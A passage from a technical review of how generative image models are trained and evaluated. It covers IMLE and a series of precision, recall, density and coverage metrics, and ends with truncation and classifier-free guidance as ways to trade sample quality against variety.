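Li and Malik first reply to Huszár that nobody can minimise reverse KL with only a training set, since it is infinite or undefined for any model that generates something new. Huszár had admitted that minimising it was extremely hard. Blurring the training set slightly, as in the smoothed lookup table, makes reverse KL finite but no more useful, because new pictures would still receive enormous penalties and the best model would copy the training set.

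The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not help either. With a finite training set, however large, it is ln 2 for every continuous generator, because a perfect discriminator only has to check whether an image belongs to the training set. Li and Malik conclude that minimising it is not consistent in the statistical sense, which requires an estimator to approach the true parameters as examples accumulate. Papers on GANs often use "consistent" to mean only that the divergence reaches its minimum when the model equals the true distribution, which is true of every divergence.

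The result applies to ideal discriminators much more than to real ones. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved it for a Gaussian and showed that the Wasserstein distance has a related problem. They took a Gaussian whose draws typically have length 1. Its distance from a set of its own samples stays above 1.1 unless the set is impractically large. But a real discriminator is a network of limited size, which can't check membership of an arbitrary list. If *F* is the set of functions such a network can compute, the distance it can detect is

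d(p, q) = max over D in F of | Eₚ[D(x)] − E_q[D(x)] |

Arora and colleagues proved that this distance can be estimated well with a number of examples roughly proportional to the network's parameter count. A finite training set is therefore informative for a real GAN, but their theorem about small discriminators implies that a small distance doesn't rule out missing modes.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, showed that GANs can learn even where the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero. They put the training data on a line and started the generator on a parallel one. A GAN with the usual −log D loss moved its line onto the data, although the divergence stays at ln 2 until the lines meet. The fit was weaker in higher-dimensional spaces. Training the discriminator 100 times per generator step worked worse than training it 10 times or fewer, as one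 would expect if a nearly perfect discriminator is less useful for training the generator.

Li and Malik's point therefore means that GANs don't minimise the divergences in the textbook theory, not that they learn nothing from finite data. The properties of those divergences may therefore not carry over to GANs. This weakens Huszár's explanation of why GAN samples look good. It equally weakens an explanation of mode dropping that Li and Malik cite, that the −log D loss resembles reverse KL.

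### Larger models as the alternative

Li and Malik's second reply is that coverage and sample quality conflict only when the model is too small for its data. Minimizing reverse KL gives up recall in that case, whereas they would enlarge the model. A larger model also needs more data, which they see as another reason to forbid dropped modes. A model that drops much of its training set may overfit the rest, and its designer might then wrongly make it smaller.

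Later developments partly support this. Zheng and colleagues observe that diffusion and autoregressive models, which are trained on likelihood or related objectives, now dominate image generation. But they repeat Huszár's complaint that forward KL spreads a model's density too widely when capacity is limited. Likelihood training had evidently not produced the best samples that strong diffusion models could generate, since their discriminator-based tuning lowered the models' FID from 1.58 to 0.97 on 64-pixel ImageNet and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 pixels. Each round of tuning took less than 1% of the original training epochs.

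The lower FIDs don't show whether the models moved along their frontiers or shifted them. Zheng and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect good coverage. They prove that a loss close to its optimum implies a small forward KL, provided that the starting model already covers the data and the tuned model stays near it. They expect likelihood training to give the starting model that coverage. But the proof is for the loss without the scaling factor they use in practice.

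### Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation

Li and Malik also proposed a way to train a GAN-style generator, whose density nobody can compute, without letting it ignore examples. Their method, Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation or IMLE, works as follows:

1. Draw *m* samples from the model, at least as many as there are training examples.
2. For each training example in a batch, find the nearest sample.
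3. Adjust the network to move each of these samples closer to its example.
4. Draw new samples and repeat.

The loss is the expected squared distance from each training example *xᵢ* to its nearest sample, summed over the examples:

E[ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖sⱼ − xᵢ‖² ]

GAN training optimizes a generator to make every sample look like data, but the generator can do this while leaving some data without any sample nearby. IMLE instead trains the generator to produce a sample near every training example. Its loss is the average squared distance from each training example to the nearest sample. Suppose that different modes are 10 units apart and that the nearest sample in the right mode is 1 unit away, so the loss is 1. Dropping a mode that holds 1% of the data would add 0.01 × (100 − 1), or about 1, which would double the loss.

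Samples tend to fall close to a training example when the model gives it a high density, which links the loss to likelihood. Li and Malik prove that a weighted version of the loss has the same optimum as maximum likelihood under certain conditions. Nobody knows the weights in advance, but they cancel if the best model gives every training example the same density. That is unlikely for photographs, since a picture of an empty sky is far easier to predict than one of a crowd. Without the weights, the method minimises an upper bound, which Li and Malik think is usually reasonably tight. The number of samples also matters, because with only one per round, the loss is lowest for a generator that always returns the average training image.

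IMLE minimises the same loss as k-means, with generated samples in place of cluster centres, which makes its original evaluation hard to interpret. Its Parzen estimate on MNIST was 257 nats, against 225 for the 2014 GAN. But k-means centres had scored higher than real images on this test, so a method that brings samples close to data would be expected to score well. Li and Malik acknowledged that a good Parzen estimate doesn't establish good density estimation, but they saw the score, together with varied and reasonably sharp samples, as some reassurance about both precision and recall.

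IMLE, like likelihood, penalizes a model heavily for omitting a mode but only lightly for undersampling one. For the mode that has 0.01 of the data and 0.0001 of the model's output, drawing five samples for each of 50,000 training images would put about 25 of the 250,000 samples in the mode. Each of the mode's 500 training images would still have a sample from that mode to match, though a less similar one than if the model sampled the mode in proportion to the data.

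*Explorative Modeling* (2026) contains a proof sketch with the same limitation, for a related objective in which the model proposes *K* candidates for each example. Leaving out a mode with share *w* worsens the objective by about wΔ²/σ², where Δ is the distance between modes and σ is the width of the noise around each candidate. Concentrating that share elsewhere improves the objective by at most log *K*, plus the improvement from fewer misses at the other modes. When the modes are far enough apart, the harm exceeds the improvement, so the best model gives each mode some probability, though not necessarily the right amount.

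Even so, *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) describes mode collapse as impossible by design under IMLE. The supporting lemma shows that if the generator can already produce something close to a given training image, a large enough batch of samples will almost certainly include such an output. It doesn't show that training makes the generator able to produce one.

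### Results of IMLE in 2026

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues improved IMLE by changing the network. Style-based generators first turn noise into a vector that controls the image's style, normally in a single pass. The new version, RTM, refines that vector repeatedly. *ROMS-IMLE* (Vashist and Li, 2026) changes the training instead. It compares the generator's output with the real image at every resolution, not only the final one. It also replaces squared distance with a loss that levels off at large distances, because sometimes an example gets a poor match only by chance, when no sample lands near it in that round.

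On a small set of flower photographs, the comparison at every resolution raised recall from 0.46 to 0.72 and precision from 0.45 to 0.79. The new loss then raised precision to 0.93, while recall stayed about the same at 0.73. A loss that levels off also weakens the pull of examples that are far from every sample, and in the original method that pull penalizes dropping a mode. The flower results show no harm from this, but they don't rule it out for rarer modes.

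These are some of the results on larger datasets, with precision and recall estimated from nearest neighbours in feature space:

| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ROMS-IMLE | 0.91 | 0.80 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | IMLE with RTM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM (diffusion) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | ROMS-IMLE | 0.79 | 0.50 | 2.56 |
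| ImageNet, 256 pixels | iMeanFlow (one-step) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.72 |

On CIFAR-10, the IMLE models have higher precision and recall, which Li and Malik would count as an outward shift. But their FIDs are about twice as high, so they are worse by that measure. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compute precision and recall against the training set, so a lookup table of the training images would score extremely well on both, and IMLE explicitly trains samples to be close to those images.

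The advantage in recall disappears on ImageNet, the most varied of these datasets. The ROMS-IMLE figures there exclude generated images that change substantially when an autoencoder compresses and restores them. This filtering lowered FID from 4.16 to 2.56 and left recall almost unchanged. ROMS-IMLE's network has 310 million parameters and iMeanFlow's has 610 million, which may explain part of the difference in recall. VAR, an autoregressive model, reaches a recall of 0.51 with 310 million parameters and 0.60 with two billion.

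## From one score to two: measuring precision and recall from samples

Li and Malik's distinction between moving along a frontier and shifting it outward is useful only if researchers can measure precision and recall separately. FID combines them into one score, which can hide differences between models. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49. One produced some digits well and left others out, while the other produced all ten badly. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's, and its predictions were spread more evenly across the digits for the second. Two GANs trained on celebrity faces had similar FIDs, 65 and 62, but the first produced reasonable faces with too many dark images, while the second produced more varied images with more artefacts.

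FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features. Both kinds of fault change these, so FID alone can't identify the cause of a poor score. Claims of progress are also harder to interpret because, as *CADMA* points out, a better FID may come from higher fidelity, greater diversity or both.

### A curve for a single model

Even with two numbers, it isn't obvious which of them a given fault should lower. Suppose half the data are cats and half are dogs, and a model produces 90% cats. One could call this too many cats, a loss of precision, or too few dogs, a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore allowed a range of answers. A model has precision *a* at recall *b* if some distribution *s* makes up a share *b* of the data and a share *a* of the model's output:

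p = b · s + (1 − b) · (the rest of the data)

q = a · s + (1 − a) · (the rest of the output)

Different choices of *s* give different pairs, and the best pairs form a curve. Sajjadi and colleagues proved that one can compute it without searching for *s*:

precision(λ) = Σₓ min( λ p(x), q(x) )

recall(λ) = Σₓ min( p(x), q(x)/λ )

Here λ is any positive number and equals the ratio of precision to recall. For the cats and dogs, setting λ to 1.8 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, which attributes the whole error to too few dogs. Setting λ to 0.2 gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which attributes it to too many cats. Setting λ to 1 gives 0.6 for both.

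These are some points on the curves for the ten-mode example:

| λ | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.0014 | 1.00 |

At λ = 1, both formulas give the overlap between the two distributions, which is one minus their total variation distance. The overlap is 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B. The highest recall on a curve is the share of the data that lies in the model's support, so B still reaches a recall of 1 because it gives every neglected mode some probability. But that probability is so small that B's precision never exceeds about 0.03 once recall passes 0.31.

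This curve describes one fixed distribution, so moving along it requires no retraining or adjustment, whereas Li and Malik's frontier compares different versions of a model.

To compare hundreds of models, Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two numbers, using a weighted average of precision and recall:

F_w = (1 + w²) · precision · recall / (w² · precision + recall)

They took the highest value on the curve twice, with *w* = 8 to favour recall and with *w* = 1/8 to favour precision. Model A gets 0.80 for precision and almost 1 for recall. Model B gets 0.97 for precision and 0.30 for recall, so its trace of probability is no longer enough to give it full recall.

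### Estimating the curve with clusters

The formulas need probabilities, and for images there are only samples. Sajjadi and colleagues turned the samples into a short list of outcomes:

1. Pass real and generated images through Inception and keep their feature vectors.
2. Pool the vectors and divide them into 20 clusters with k-means.
3. Let p(x) be the share of real images in cluster *x*, and q(x) the share of generated images.
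4. Compute the curve, then repeat the clustering several times and average the results.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the sets with four and six classes had similar FID against a reference with five, but their precision-recall curves were very different. The set with four classes had lower recall, and the set with six had lower precision. The method can also detect some loss of variety within a class. In a comparison of two GANs that produced only the digit 1, one produced only upright strokes, while the other also produced some tilted ones and had slightly higher recall.

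Researchers had long believed that GANs make sharp images but drop modes, while VAEs make blurry images but cover more modes. Sajjadi and colleagues tested this by training seven types of GAN and a VAE with 100 different settings each. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the VAEs generally had lower precision, higher recall or both, though they limited their conclusion to this dataset. Richardson and Weiss had found that a VAE matched the proportions of faces worse than most GANs did. The two results don't contradict each other, because Richardson and Weiss's score was sensitive to blur and also counted surpluses.

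### Counting with nearest neighbours

In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) criticized the use of clusters. If a model makes many images that closely resemble one another, they may fill a cluster that contains no real images, and the measured precision is then low even if the images are realistic. Among four setups of StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces, the clustering method gave the lowest precision to the one that made high-quality but very similar pictures.

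They returned to the two ends of the curve. Precision is then the probability that a generated image falls in the support of the data, and recall is the probability that a real image falls in the support of the model. The remaining problem is to estimate a support from samples:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and compute their feature vectors with VGG-16, another network trained to classify photographs.
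2. Around each real vector, draw a ball that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the balls approximate the support of the data.
3. Precision is the share of generated vectors that lie in at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated vectors in the same way, using their generated neighbours. Recall is the share of real vectors that lie in at least one of them.

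The method can be worked through by hand using points on a line, with each ball reaching only to the nearest neighbour. The real points are 10, 20, 30, 110 and 120, which form two modes, and the generated points are 14, 22, 26, 34 and 50. Every real ball has a radius of 10, so together the real balls cover 0 to 40 and 100 to 130. Four of the five generated points lie inside these ranges, so precision is 0.8. The generated balls have radii of 8, 4, 4, 8 and 16 and together cover 6 to 66. This range contains the real points 10, 20 and 30 but not 110 or 120, so recall is 0.6.

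The number of neighbours is a compromise between balls so small that they leave holes in the support and balls so large that they extend beyond it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose three because it kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in most of their tests.

One test with a known answer used ten Gaussian clusters in the plane. The real data came from five of them, and a hypothetical generator covered from one to all ten. When it covered fewer than five, precision was perfect and recall equalled the fraction of the real clusters covered. When it covered more than five, recall was perfect and precision equalled the fraction of the output that belonged to real clusters. The clustering method did about as well, apart from some artefacts. The generator always either covered a cluster properly or omitted it, so the test did not include a mode that was merely rare.

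The new scores revealed problems in real generators that FID had missed. BigGAN's images of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs but very low recall. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so a model can miss most of the variation and still produce images close to the data in feature space.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared StyleGAN training configurations. Snapshots from a single run differed widely in precision and recall, so for each configuration they kept the snapshots that no other snapshot beat on both. These snapshots form a frontier close to Li and Malik's. Removing a layer meant to encourage variety gave higher precision and lower recall, a move along the frontier. Switching off progressive growing, in which training starts with small images and works up to large ones, made both worse. Configurations with high recall mostly scored better on FID, so a researcher who tuned for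 FID alone would usually have chosen recall over precision, perhaps without knowing it.

### Density and coverage

A year later Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that the nearest-neighbour scores failed some basic checks. When they drew both sets of samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, although a perfect match should give 1. A perfect model of small ImageNet pictures might therefore not score much higher than the recall of 0.63 that many diffusion models reach, so that figure doesn't mean that 37% of the data is missing.

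The scores are also sensitive to outliers. If the worst generated point in the example on a line moves from 50 to 75, its distance to the nearest real point grows from 20 to 35. Its nearest generated neighbour is now 41 units away, so its ball stretches from 34 to 116 and includes the real point at 110. This worse sample raises recall from 0.6 to 0.8. Naeem and colleagues saw the same effect with StyleGAN, where adding the most distorted images to the rest raised recall by more than 11% on celebrity faces and more than 15% on bedrooms.

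They replace recall with coverage, the share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated point. Since the balls are now built from the real data, a stray generated sample can't enlarge them. In the example, coverage is 0.6 whether the bad point is at 50 or at 75, because the balls around 110 and 120 stay empty.

Their replacement for precision, density, counts how many real balls contain each generated point, averages this over the generated points, and divides by *k*, the number of neighbours that sets the size of the balls. A real outlier has a large ball, and under the old rule a generator could get perfect precision by placing all its samples inside it. Density gives such samples little credit compared with samples in a crowded region, which lie in many balls. Unlike a proportion, density can exceed 1. In the example, the generated points lie in 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 real balls,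 so density is 7/5, or 1.4.

Both scores have known values for a perfect model. Density averages exactly 1. For coverage, take a real point and look at its nearest neighbours among the real and generated points together. Each of them is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball contains no generated point only if the nearest *k* are all real, so for large samples

expected coverage = 1 − 1/2ᵏ

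Naeem and colleagues chose *k* = 5, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969, and used 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples. In the test with identical Gaussians, the measured coverage was 0.97. Nobody can derive a comparable expected value for the older precision and recall metrics, because their expected values depend on the shape and dimension of the data.

The most important difference between recall and coverage is that coverage falls sooner when modes become rare. When Naeem and colleagues deleted modes one at a time from a model of a ten-mode mixture, both measures fell. When they instead gradually shifted probability from nine modes to the tenth, coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't fall until the tenth mode held 90% of the output. They got the same result with handwritten digits.

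This happens because nearest-neighbour balls grow as samples become scarce. Suppose each of the ten modes in the running example is a separate cloud of images. In 10,000 samples, Model B would produce about ten images from its seven neglected modes combined. For most of these, the third-nearest generated neighbour would be in a different mode, so their balls would be wide enough to contain a whole neglected mode, and recall would count the real images in that mode as covered. Coverage uses balls around real images, which don't grow when generated samples are scarce. If the model samples a region at *r* times the correct rate, the argument above gives a coverage there of 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵏ. With *k* = 5, this is 0.87 at half the correct rate, 0.38 at a tenth and 0.05 at a hundredth.

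| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the curve (precision, recall) | 0.80, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| F-scores (precision, recall) | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.30 |
| Density, coverage (*k* = 5) | 0.80, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.30 |

Judged by the ends of the curve, B is perfect. The other two pairs of scores reveal the seven modes it drops.

The choice of feature space can matter as much as the choice of formula. Naeem and colleagues used VGG-16, which was trained on photographs, to measure recall on spectrograms of spoken digits. A generator that covered a range of digits got a recall of only 0.029. Its recall was 0.572 when they replaced VGG-16 with an untrained network with random weights. The two networks showed similar trends on photographs of faces.

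### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, addressed the same weakness by using many supports instead of one. If a collection of cat photographs is mostly tabbies and calicos, with a few caracals, a model that produces all three but mostly caracals has the right support. Its ideal precision and recall are therefore both 1, even though it produces the three kinds of cat in the wrong proportions.

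The α-support of a distribution is the smallest region that holds a share α of its probability. At α = 0.9, it leaves out the least typical tenth. From this Alaa and colleagues define two quantities:

- **α-precision** is the probability that a generated sample falls in the α-support of the data.
- **β-recall** is the probability that a real sample falls in the β-support of the model.

Setting α and β to 1 gives back ordinary precision and recall. For a perfect model, α-precision equals α and β-recall equals β at every level, since 90% of its output should fall in the region that holds the most typical 90% of the data. Alaa and colleagues proved that only a perfect model achieves this. The model that favours caracals fails, because far less than 90% of its output falls in that region. To get a single number for each curve, they measure its average distance from the ideal line:

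integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ | α-precision − α | dα

The formula for recall is the same with β.

The smallest region that holds a given share of the data is hard to find in a high-dimensional space. Alaa and colleagues therefore train a network to map the real data into a ball with typical examples near the centre, so that each α-support is a smaller ball. The scores then depend on how well the network places typical examples near the centre.

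In their test on handwritten digits, they replaced a growing fraction of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Ordinary precision and recall didn't change until none of the other digits were left. Integrated β-recall fell throughout, and integrated α-precision stayed the same, as it should, because the individual images were no worse.

Alaa and colleagues ran a more practical test on the records of 99,557 Covid patients in Brazil. They used four generators to produce artificial versions of the records, then trained a model on each version to predict which real patients would die. They measured its accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The generator with the best ordinary precision led to a score of 0.55, while the one with the best integrated α-precision led to 0.79. The comparison is small, with only four generators, but it shows that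 a generator can produce plausible records in the wrong proportions and be almost useless for training a predictor.

None of these scores penalises copying, so Alaa and colleagues added a third, authenticity. It treats a generated record as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training record than that record is to any other training record. They used it to score entries in a competition for artificial intensive-care data. The winning entry had added noise to real records, much like the smoothed lookup table of 2015. It did well on precision and recall but was among the worst on authenticity. Authenticity also flags records that aren't copies, so it shouldn't be read as a literal count. A fresh draw from a smooth distribution and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours at least half the time, so even an ideal generator would appear to copy about half its output or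 more.

Density, coverage, α-precision and β-recall turned out to have their own failures. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025) reaches that conclusion about all four.

### Precision and recall as a classifier's errors

Sajjadi and colleagues had defined their curve for a finite list of outcomes. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, extended it to any pair of distributions and gave it a second interpretation. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an image is real or generated. It can call a real image generated, or call a generated image real. For each λ, the precision on the curve is the smallest achievable value of

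λ × (share of real images called generated) + (share of generated images called real)

The best classifier labels an image real when λp(x) is at least q(x). For Model B at λ = 1, it labels the three favoured modes generated and the other seven real, because B produces the favoured modes more often than they occur in the data. It mislabels 0.3 of the real images and 0.001 of the generated ones, which add up to the 0.301 found earlier. A bad generator's images are easy to detect, so the errors are small and the precision is low.

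This lets an evaluator estimate the curve without clusters, by training a classifier on part of the samples and measuring its two error rates on the rest. Any classifier other than the best one makes the weighted sum of these error rates larger, so apart from sampling noise the estimated curve lies on or above the true one. The evaluator therefore knows that any error is likely to make the model look better than it is.

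Simon and colleagues compared the two estimators on cases where the true curve was known. In one, the reference set was celebrity photographs, about 60% of them of women, and the "model" set contained only women. The true curve has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and then drops sharply. The classifier recovered this drop, but the clustering method blurred it for every number of clusters they tried. In another case, both sets had 80 ImageNet classes, only some of them in common. The clustering method used 20 clusters, too few to separate 80 classes, so it grouped different classes together and made the two sets look much more alike than they were.

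The classifier still needs a feature space. On raw pixels, a good enough classifier could use tiny artefacts alone to separate real from generated images without error, so precision and recall would both be zero for every existing generator. Perfect discriminators cause the same problem in the theory of GANs.

Simon and colleagues also connected the precision-recall curve to the "mode collapse region" from the work on PacGAN. That region shows whether some set of images has a large share of the data but a small share of the model's output. For Model B, one such set has 0.7 of the data and 0.001 of the output. The region's boundary is the ROC curve of the best classifier, so it is built from the same two error rates as the precision-recall curve.

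### Divergence frontiers

Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2020), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, fitted the curve and the nearest-neighbour scores into one family. They take a third distribution *s*, measure its divergence from the data and from the model, and look for choices of *s* that make both small. The best pairs of divergences form a frontier. For the divergence they use a family due to Rényi, with an adjustable order *t*:

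D_t(s ‖ p) = 1/(t − 1) · ln Σₓ s(x)ᵗ p(x)¹⁻ᵗ

As *t* approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As *t* grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio s(x)/p(x), and the frontier becomes Sajjadi and colleagues' curve. To see why, recall that *s* makes up a share *b* of the data. Then p(x) is at least b · s(x) everywhere, so the largest possible *b* is one divided by the largest ratio. Therefore

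recall = exp( −D_∞(s ‖ p) ) and precision = exp( −D_∞(s ‖ q) )

At order zero, the divergence depends only on supports and gives the two quantities that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate. Their weakness is that a trace of probability counts as much as a large amount.

The framework also explains a bias in the clustering method. Djolonga and colleagues proved that grouping outcomes together can never make two distributions look further apart, so with enough samples the measured curve is at least as good as the true one. Using more clusters reduces this bias but leaves fewer samples in each, so chance differences can make the curve look worse than the true one.

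### The return to whole curves

Most researchers nevertheless report two numbers, usually estimates of the ends of the curve. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue that the ends are the wrong things to estimate. Two Gaussians of the same width, for example, both have positive density everywhere, so their ideal precision and recall are 1 however far apart they are. The ends also depend on the tails of the distributions, where there are the fewest samples.

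One of their test cases shows what the middle of the curve adds. The data and the model are both mixtures of well-separated Gaussians, with these weights:

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model drops the first mode, invents the fourth and gets the proportions of the other two badly wrong. Without the tails, the curve ends at a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, but at λ = 1 both are only 0.3. The ends reflect only the dropped and invented modes, while the middle also reflects the wrong proportions. With the tails included, both ends are exactly 1 and contain no information about the model.

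Sykes and colleagues showed that the popular scores fit Simon and colleagues' interpretation, which *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) had begun to show. Nearest-neighbour precision, for example, is the error rate of a classifier that calls an image real if it lies in any ball around a real sample. Each real sample is the centre of its own ball, so the classifier's only errors are the generated images it calls real, and their share of all generated images is the precision. Coverage corresponds to a slightly different classifier. Sykes and colleagues extended each score to a whole curve by varying the classifier's threshold.

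They also proposed an estimator that classifies each new image as real or generated by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the samples. Half the samples serve as potential neighbours and the other half are used to measure the errors. The number of neighbours consulted grows with the square root of the number of samples. They proved that the estimate approaches the true curve as samples accumulate. For a related method, they derived an error bound that shrinks slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/(d + 2)), where *N* is the number of samples and *d* the number of dimensions. In 64 dimensions, halving the bound would take 2⁶⁶ times as many samples.

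On the four-mode mixture, the new estimator and the extended version of coverage came close to the true curve, while the extended version of nearest-neighbour precision and recall missed the effect of the wrong proportions. The order was reversed in other tests. To get realistic distributions with known curves, Sykes and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of real and StyleGAN faces. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall did best when the two distributions were different and worst when they were identical, because it tends to underestimate. Sykes and colleagues did not name any estimator as the best overall.

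Other researchers use the curves for diagnosis. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) proposes training the same model several times from different starting points and drawing a curve for each. The spread of the curves shows how much the result depends on chance. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) tries to locate the faults by estimating a ratio at each point. The ratio is near 0 where the model produces implausible output and near 2 where it fails to cover the data.

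Sykes and colleagues also tried the estimators on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. They generated two sets of mountain landscapes with the same prompt and settings, so precision and recall should both have been 1. The nearest-neighbour method gave 0.73 and 0.74. Coverage and its counterpart for precision both gave 0.97, and the new estimator gave 1.

Then they compared 40,000 pictures made from the prompt "butterfly" with 40,000 made from "blue butterfly". If the first set is treated as the data, the second should have low recall and fairly high precision. The nearest-neighbour method gave the expected pattern, with a recall of 0.21 and a precision of 0.65. The coverage method gave a recall of 0.42 and a precision of only 0.14. The low precision may be partly real, because the blue butterflies in the "butterfly" set mostly had white backgrounds, while those in the "blue butterfly"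 set had more varied ones. But nobody knows the true curve for these pictures, so we can't tell from this experiment which estimate is closer.

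## Truncation and guidance: buying better images with less variety

Developers can change a trained image model's precision and recall without retraining it by changing how they draw samples. They use truncation with GANs and guidance with diffusion models. Both usually improve individual images but make the collection less varied. Li and Malik would call this a move along the model's frontier.

### Truncation in GANs

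During training, BigGAN draws each entry of its noise vector from a standard normal distribution. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) found in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that drawing from a narrower distribution after training produced better images. They set a threshold and redrew any entry whose magnitude exceeded it. With a threshold near zero, the noise vectors are almost the same, and so are the images of a given class.

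Truncation can give the generator inputs that practically never occurred in training. The 128-pixel model's noise vector has 120 entries. About 95% of standard normal draws lie within 2 of zero, but only 0.4% of noise vectors have all 120 entries in that range. For a threshold of 0.5, the share is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Some of the larger models produced saturated, distorted images when given truncated noise. A penalty on similarity between filters in the same layer raised the share of models that tolerated truncation from 16% to 60%.

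Brock and colleagues reported these scores for BigGAN at 128 pixels:

| Truncation | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 99 |
| Set for the best FID | 7.7 | 127 |
| Set to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 9.6 | 166 |
| Set for the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

In the last row, BigGAN's images are easier for the classifier to label than real photographs, but their FID is about three times as high as without truncation.

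In StyleGAN, the usual truncation acts on the style vector *v*, which the network computes from its noise, and pulls it towards its average, v̄:

v′ = v̄ + ψ(v − v̄)

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 gives one average style. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used their nearest-neighbour scores to measure precision and recall at different values of ψ. At ψ = 0, precision was high and recall was zero. As ψ rose to 1, precision fell and recall rose.

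They also compared several ways of truncating StyleGAN. Restricting the input noise gave a clearly worse tradeoff between quality and variety than restricting the style vector, and moving unusual vectors to the edge of a high-density region worked better than discarding them. A deliberately crude method replaced a random subset of the vectors with the average. This raised precision, because the average face counts as realistic every time it appears. Recall also rose slightly, because the nearest-neighbour balls grow when samples are scarce. The method looked much worse when they replaced recall with FID, which also responds to kinds of images appearing in the wrong proportions.

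### Guidance in diffusion models

The obvious equivalents of truncation fail in diffusion models. For example, reducing the noise that the sampler adds produces blurry pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier instead. At each denoising step, they pushed the image in the direction that most increased the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class, multiplied by a scale. When the diffusion model was trained without labels, they needed a scale above 1. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but the images didn't look like that class.

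These are their results for a model that was trained with labels, on 256-pixel ImageNet:

| Classifier scale | Precision | Recall | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 | 101 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 | 187 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 | 284 |

At the strongest guidance setting, the diffusion model had about the same precision and recall as BigGAN-deep, which scored 0.87 for precision and 0.28 for recall. Guidance gave a better trade-off between the two than BigGAN-deep's truncation only up to a certain precision.

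Other changes improve precision and recall together. To make 512-pixel images, Dhariwal and Nichol generated smaller ones and enlarged them with a second diffusion model. Compared with a single unguided model, this raised precision from 0.73 to 0.75 and recall from 0.60 to 0.64, and lowered FID from 23.24 to 9.96. Guiding the single model instead lowered FID to 7.72 but reduced recall to 0.42. A better classifier also helps a little. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. At a guidance scale of 4, precision was 0.89 and recall 0.39, compared with 0.86 and 0.37 for an ordinary classifier.

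Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They suspected that following its gradients might improve FID and the Inception Score merely by fooling classifiers, on which both scores depend. They train one network with class labels but hide the label on a random share of the examples, so that the network can denoise with or without it. If D(x, c) is its estimate of the clean image given the label *c*, and D(x) is its estimate without a label, the sampler uses

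D_w = D(x) + w [ D(x, c) − D(x) ]

A weight of *w* = 1 means no guidance, and larger weights amplify the label's effect. (Ho and Salimans use 0 for no guidance, so their weights are 1 lower than those here.) The label can also be a text prompt, and large image generators all rely heavily on this method.

| Guidance weight | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
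| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

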